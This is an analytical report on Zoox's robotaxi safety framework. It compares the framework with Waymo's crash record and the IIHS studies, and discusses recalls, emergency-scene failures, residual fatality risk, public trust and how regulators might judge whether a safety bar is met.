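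| Event | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 3 million miles | Most allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 4.06 | 12.2 | 6 |
| Injury crash, including unreported ones (Waymo) | 3.77 | 11.3 | 5 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo) | 1.61 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.21 | 0.6 | Too few miles |
| Death (national average) | 0.012 | 0.04 | Too few miles |

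Zoox has therefore driven enough miles to test the collision and injury parts of CIF, but not enough to test the fatality part or confirm a large safety margin over human drivers. Even a record with no injury crashes would show only that the robotaxi was about 3.8 times safer than people. The figures are approximate because Zoox drives mainly in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and human crash rates differ greatly between cities.

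Most collisions are minor. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported to the government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Correctly predicting the number of minor collisions is only weak evidence that a model can predict deaths, which may involve a fast crash at an intersection or a pedestrian stepping out at night. Zoox's confidence about deaths therefore has to come mostly from its simulations.

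### Waymo's record and the dispute over it

Waymo also prepares a safety case before it deploys a vehicle. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write in *Building a credible case for safety* that the safety case aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo has a much longer driving record than Zoox to present alongside its safety case. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human driver in the vehicle, or about 90 times Zoox's total.

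Waymo compares the number of crashes its vehicles have had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It estimates the human number from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in its cities, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the count of injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them. By this method, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, less than a fifth of the 1,023 human drivers would have had. It had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers.

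Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes, which include other drivers hitting the robotaxi from behind, fell by only 48%.

Teoh and colleagues instead read the official reports of 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. About 22% of the crashes met or might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. The judgments are subjective, but they counted every doubtful case as reportable, which made the result less favorable to Waymo.

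The studies all found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Another part is probably because Waymo focused on the busier streets its cars use, while the IIHS researchers covered the whole urban area. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury rate is about a tenth of the human rate in its own comparison and about a quarter in the IIHS comparison.

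Six months before the IIHS study, David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued in Bloomberg that the evidence was still insufficient. Henry Liu, who leads a self-driving research center at the University of Michigan, told Zipper he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and did not have the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The IIHS study largely resolves the complaint about bias, although its mileage data still comes from Waymo.

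Henry Liu also objected that Waymo drove mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which only partly addresses this objection. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their miles in California. The IIHS researchers accept that having nobody inside to injure accounts for some of the reduction in injuries, but it does not explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds.

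Koopman also said that new software could make the next version much more dangerous, so companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, answered that Waymo tests and reviews every major update before release. Zoox's approach has an advantage here in theory, because CIF is an estimate for the version about to go on the road, while a crash record describes the versions that produced it.

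The dispute over deaths is harder to settle. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, said that this was a worse rate than the human average of one death per 80 million miles. But he was comparing the number of fatal crashes Waymo was involved in with the number of deaths in human driving. Human drivers in the IIHS data are involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which would mean 2.8 crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's total is slightly lower, but two crashes are far too few to support a conclusion. Victor agreed that Waymo lacked the mileage for conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman thought it would need about 2 billion miles.

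Zipper also objected that robotaxis could increase traffic. If self-driving cars are 20% safer and people drive 30% more, crashes rise by 4%. A large safety margin like the one Levinson wants is a good answer, since traffic would have to grow fivefold to cancel a fivefold improvement.

None of these arguments can be applied to Zoox yet. Joseph Young, a spokesman for IIHS, told Zipper that there was not enough data on Zoox's service to draw any conclusions.

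### The figures Zoox has not published

The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) says the main gap in the framework is that Zoox never defines how much safer counts as significant and does not give the figure its fleet reaches. Zoox has not published the values of its human benchmark either.

The missing margin could be almost any size. If Zoox used Waymo's benchmark for injuries, one crash every 265,000 miles, a target 10% safer would be one every 295,000 miles, and a target ten times safer would be one every 2.65 million. Zoox could call either of them "significantly safer". The choice of benchmark could matter as much as the margin. The two San Francisco figures differ fivefold, so a robotaxi that was five times safer than human drivers by one benchmark could be average by the other.

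Zoox, rather than a regulator, sets the safety target, makes the estimate and decides whether the vehicle has passed. NHTSA granted Zoox its exemption because it found the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every federal vehicle standard, but those standards do not cover how well software drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's ruling that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, and that the agency could not demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption.

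The framework is still useful because outsiders can question the choice of databases, the weighting of simulations or the parity rule for rare cases, which they could not do when Levinson said only that Zoox had met an internal standard. But they cannot check the result. NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, but nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate without the matching mileage.

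Zoox could close most of the gap by publishing its benchmark, target and current estimate for each level of severity, along with its driverless mileage. The collision figures would be the most useful, because outsiders could soon compare the estimate with actual crashes. Zoox may be reluctant to make a numerical promise that lawyers could quote after a crash. But Levinson has asked for proof since 2021, and a calculation that only Zoox can see gives the public no reason to trust its robotaxis.

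## Crashes, recalls and public trust once passengers ride, 2025 and 2026

Zoox began giving the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025. It had hoped to charge for them by the end of that year, but Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the company had dropped that date and would wait for regulators. It added free rides in San Francisco in November. In December, Levinson said Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the Bay Area later that year (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*).

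That timetable slipped too. The federal exemption that Zoox needed came on 30 July 2026 and lasts two years. Williams (2026) reported in *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* that Zoox started charging in Las Vegas in August and added its first airport service in September. In early December Las Vegas was still the only city where passengers paid. CFi.CN reported that Zoox planned to enlarge its San Francisco fleet considerably within months but did not expect to charge there until early or mid-2027. The wait for permission explains at least part of this slow start, so the delay does not simply reflect Zoox's caution.

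### The recalls

A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the operator installs across its own fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after two Toyota Highlanders running its software braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind and were injured. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, according to 快科技's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, and NHTSA closed the case once it was satisfied that the update had fixed the braking.

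Two more recalls followed in May 2025. In Las Vegas, an empty robotaxi collided with a car approaching from the side after wrongly predicting what the car would do. Zoox updated its prediction software. In San Francisco, a person riding an electric scooter ran into a robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move again, though it did not touch the rider. Zoox changed the software to keep the vehicle still when somebody might be lying close by. Better sensing alone would probably not have prevented either failure, which fits the IIHS finding that most crashes would still happen with perfect sensing.

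In December 2025 Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because their software could drive them across the yellow line into the oncoming lane. In July 2026 it recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one failed to recognize heavy smoke on 20 June and drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, according to IT之家's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026), which cites CNBC. The Next Web counted this as Zoox's fourth software recall in roughly 13 months and noted that the regulator had already demanded fixes for vehicles that interfere with emergency crews.

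The number of vehicles in a recall is a poor guide to how serious the defect is. The recalls of 258 and 332 vehicles were larger than the whole robotaxi fleet of July 2026, presumably because they included test cars. A recall also doesn't show that a vehicle was more dangerous than a human driver. A defect that causes one crash every 10 million miles would justify a recall, but it would barely affect a comparison with people, who crash far more often. Software also has an advantage over human drivers because one update can correct every vehicle.

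Levinson announced in October 2024 that Zoox had reached its internal standard of readiness. The later recalls show that a vehicle could meet this standard and still have several serious undiscovered faults.

### What 123 collisions can and cannot show

Dividing Zoox's driverless mileage by the 123 collisions NHTSA had logged by March 2026 gives a misleading collision rate. According to Masters of Scale, a business podcast that interviewed Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, in May 2026, the company has driven 2 million driverless miles. That would mean one collision about every 16,000 miles, almost nine times the human drivers' average rate of one every 141,000 miles.

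The calculation is probably wrong because autonomous mode can include test cars with a safety driver, whose miles are not driverless. Zoox's vehicles would need to have driven about 17 million miles in autonomous mode for 123 collisions to match the human rate. That distance also depends on which collisions count. Teoh and colleagues' upper estimate is that 22% of self-driving vehicles' collisions are serious enough for a police report. At that share, Zoox would have had about 27 such crashes and would need fewer than 7 million miles to match human drivers in the urban areas they studied. Without the actual mileage, Zoox's crash rate could be much better or much worse than that of human drivers.

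The count does not show fault either. A robotaxi hit by a truck while waiting at a red light adds one collision to the total, as does a robotaxi that runs the light and crashes. But leaving out every crash in which the other driver was legally at fault would be a mistake. The motorcyclists who hit the Highlanders from behind would usually be blamed, yet Zoox's software had created the danger by braking for no good reason. It would be fairer to report every crash, along with a judgment of whether a competent human driver in the robotaxi's place would have avoided it, so that outsiders could check that judgment.

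### Failures that a crash rate misses

A robotaxi can cause harm without hitting anything. If it blocks a fire engine for two minutes, someone in a burning building several streets away may die, and no crash database will connect the death to the robotaxi. The crash benchmark for human drivers leaves out such harm too, so a robotaxi could crash a fifth as often as human drivers and still make a city's emergency service worse.

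According to the design firm ZURB, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in the week of Zoox's exemption, after self-driving cars had blocked ambulances, entered crime scenes and missed cones and flares. The bill would let officials clear robotaxis out of an area during an emergency without waiting for the operator to act. San Francisco's fire chief also complained that robotaxis were dropping off passengers in front of fire stations, though each drop-off may be safe by the usual measures.

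Robotaxis can also fail together. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) describes how many Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco during a power outage that knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Waymo's cars call for remote guidance when they meet a dead traffic light. That is sensible for one broken light, but in a citywide outage many cars call at once, just as the network is failing. Human drivers vary in how well they handle dead lights, but they don't all stop for the same reason. An average per mile doesn't show this difference, because a thousand stops produce the same average whether they are a nuisance spread over many days or happen in the same hour and can paralyze a city.

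Sudden braking can hurt the people inside as well. Data from the US workplace safety agency, which 快科技 summarizes, include about two dozen injuries to safety drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, up to eight of them at Zoox. They included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and most came from hard braking or abrupt swerves rather than collisions. The injuries happened in converted test cars, not in Zoox's own robotaxi. Even so, software that brakes for every object it is unsure about may avoid some collisions but put its passengers and people in following vehicles at greater risk of injury.

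### Levinson's case against being first

In early December 2026, Levinson argued that being first in robotaxis is not necessarily an advantage. According to CFi.CN's Chinese paraphrase, a company needs thousands of vehicles to make a profit, but the more miles they drive, the more likely an accident becomes, and an accident can damage public trust or bring tighter regulation. A company that enters later can learn from its competitors' difficulties in expanding.

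Zoox had expressed this idea before. Asked about being behind Waymo and Cruise, Evans told Fortune (2024) that in tech "sometimes being first has been good. And sometimes it hasn't." The view is convenient for a company that is behind and whose plans to charge passengers had slipped, but it could still be right. Recent events at Waymo offer a way to test it.

CFi.CN accurately describes Waymo's trouble on freeways alongside Levinson's remarks, but it is not clear whether he raised the example himself. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June 2026. Waymo updated their software, but its cars kept entering construction zones. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is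 Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). California's order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so Waymo itself chose to pause rides there.

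This supports Levinson's warning about regulation, but not quite for the reason he gave. The state acted because Waymo's cars kept making the same dangerous mistake after an attempted repair, not because the company's crash total had grown with its mileage. Waymo's favorable published crash statistics were of little use in its defense because they exclude freeways.

Invented figures can illustrate Levinson's point about mileage. Suppose human drivers crash 4 times per million miles and robotaxis 0.8 times, and each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year.

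| In one year | 100 robotaxis | 5,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 5 million | 250 million |
| Robotaxi crashes | 4 | 200 |
| Human drivers' crashes over the same distance | 20 | 1,000 |
| Crashes avoided | 16 | 800 |

The robotaxis crash 80% less often than people at either fleet size, but the public sees fifty times as many robotaxi crashes from the larger fleet and doesn't see the 800 crashes avoided. The larger fleet is plausible, because the exemption's limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would allow 5,000 over two years.

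A higher safety standard can't solve this problem by itself. To have only 4 crashes a year with 5,000 vehicles, Zoox would need a rate of 0.016 crashes per million miles, 1/250 of the human rate in the example. If people judge robotaxis by the number of crashes in the news, any company that grows will lose trust, however safe its vehicles are. The margin Levinson wants protects trust only if people also learn to judge by the crash rate.

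Staying small also puts people at risk. If passengers who cannot get one of the 5,000 robotaxis travel the same distance with human drivers, they will be in many more crashes. These crashes hurt people even though they don't damage Zoox's reputation.

A better safety argument for growing slowly, which Levinson's remark about learning from others only touches on, is that a small fleet limits the damage from each new fault. Suppose the software has an unknown fault that appears once every million miles, and engineers need a month to correct it after it first appears. During that month, 100 vehicles would probably encounter the fault once or not at all, while 5,000 would encounter it about 21 times. But the smaller fleet would also take longer to find the fault, about ten weeks on average instead of a day or two. It is therefore sensible to expand in steps that are large enough to reveal new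 faults but small enough to limit the damage they do.

Learning from competitors helps Zoox only where their faults resemble its own. Waymo's trouble with construction zones is a reason for Zoox to test its vehicles there, but it doesn't show how Zoox's software will behave. Other companies' years of robotaxi driving also didn't prevent a Zoox vehicle from entering the smoke in Las Vegas.

The history of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, more strongly supports Levinson's fear of a backlash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. After this one crash, California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business. But the state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, so the case is as much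 about candor after a crash as about how many miles a company should drive before one.

### Accepting that a robotaxi will kill someone

Any "safer than a human" standard allows some residual risk, which is the risk of harm that remains after all safety measures have been taken. If the 5,000 robotaxis above were also five times safer than people in terms of deaths, they would be involved in about 0.6 deaths a year at the 2024 national rate, or one every 20 months, compared with about three a year for human drivers over the same distance. A fleet of 100 such vehicles would run for an average of 84 years before its first death. A company can therefore avoid discussing residual risk while its fleet is small, but not once it has enough vehicles to make money.

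Levinson does not appear to have said publicly how many deaths he would accept, or how Zoox should respond to the first one. In his December remarks, he assumed that accidents would come with mileage. Zoox must have considered internally how many deaths to accept, because it checks the fatality part of CIF against an unpublished target. A target of one-fifth of the national fatality rate, for example, would mean accepting one death every 420 million miles.

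Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of Waymo, answered more directly when an interviewer at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2025 asked her whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. She said she thought it would, and that the challenge was to make sure society held companies to a high enough safety standard. Her answer is compatible with Levinson's view that people are stricter with machines, since they might accept a few deaths from robotaxis but not as many as they accept from human drivers. The two differ more in emphasis, as Levinson talks mostly about the standard a developer should meet before launch, while Mawakana gave the public a part in setting it.

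An average also leaves out who bears the remaining risk. Suppose that over some distance human drivers kill 70 people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians, while robotaxis kill 5 and 35. Total deaths fall by 60%, which would satisfy a standard based on total deaths, but more pedestrians die, and they never agreed to take part and may never ride in a robotaxi. Society might reasonably accept a smaller total of deaths and still refuse to shift the danger onto pedestrians. Zoox's separate tests for rare encounters with pedestrians and cyclists are meant to prevent such an outcome, but a published death rate for each group would be better evidence.

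Polls suggest that most Americans still do not trust self-driving vehicles. AAA, the US motoring organization, found in early 2025 that 13% of drivers would trust one enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to. Zoox had not yet opened to the public, and many of the respondents had probably never seen a robotaxi. Trust rose between the two polls while Waymo was expanding quickly, so growth does not automatically reduce trust, but the rise is too small to prove much about Levinson's theory. In August 2026, Axios still described a lack of public trust that even Waymo's openness about its data had not overcome.

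### Who should judge whether the bar is met

Levinson's caution leaves Zoox to decide how safe its robotaxis should be and how quickly its fleet should grow. A careful company may judge both well, but it also has an interest in launching. ConsumerAffairs' *Zoox opens San Francisco robotaxi service* criticized Zoox for being less open than Waymo, which has a public safety database.

The recalls give some reason to want an outside judge. NHTSA had been investigating the sudden braking for ten months when Zoox recalled the vehicles, and it was already pressing the industry about emergency scenes before the recall over smoke. Zoox might have corrected both faults on its own, but it cannot claim that its internal process worked without outside pressure in either case. California's action against Waymo is a clearer example, because the state stopped a practice that Waymo had tried and failed to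 fix.

Evans called for regulation in August 2026, less than two weeks after the exemption, in an interview about the fire scene (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*, Fox Business). Her position is compatible with Levinson's, since a company can hold itself to a high standard and also want the law to impose one on its competitors. Regulation could protect Zoox from a careless rival whose crash turns the public against all robotaxis.

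But rules can also favor the company that helps shape them. The libertarian magazine Reason has raised concerns about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Zoox is the only company with a commercial exemption of this kind, and NHTSA has said that its oversight will "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". The agency has also started a three-year partnership with an industry consortium to gather data and develop a national safety standard, and it plans to let developers certify their own vehicles as compliant. If that standard required only a safety case approved by the developer, it would turn Zoox's present practice into law without adding an independent check.

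A more useful arrangement would let the regulator set a minimum safety standard and leave companies free to exceed it. The regulator would need data on each company's mileage, crashes and interference with emergency crews, and the power to restrict a fleet that repeats a dangerous mistake. It could allow robotaxis on the road without first deciding how much safer than human drivers they must be. Levinson could still hold Zoox to a stricter standard, and the regulator could use its data to tell the public whether Zoox was meeting it.
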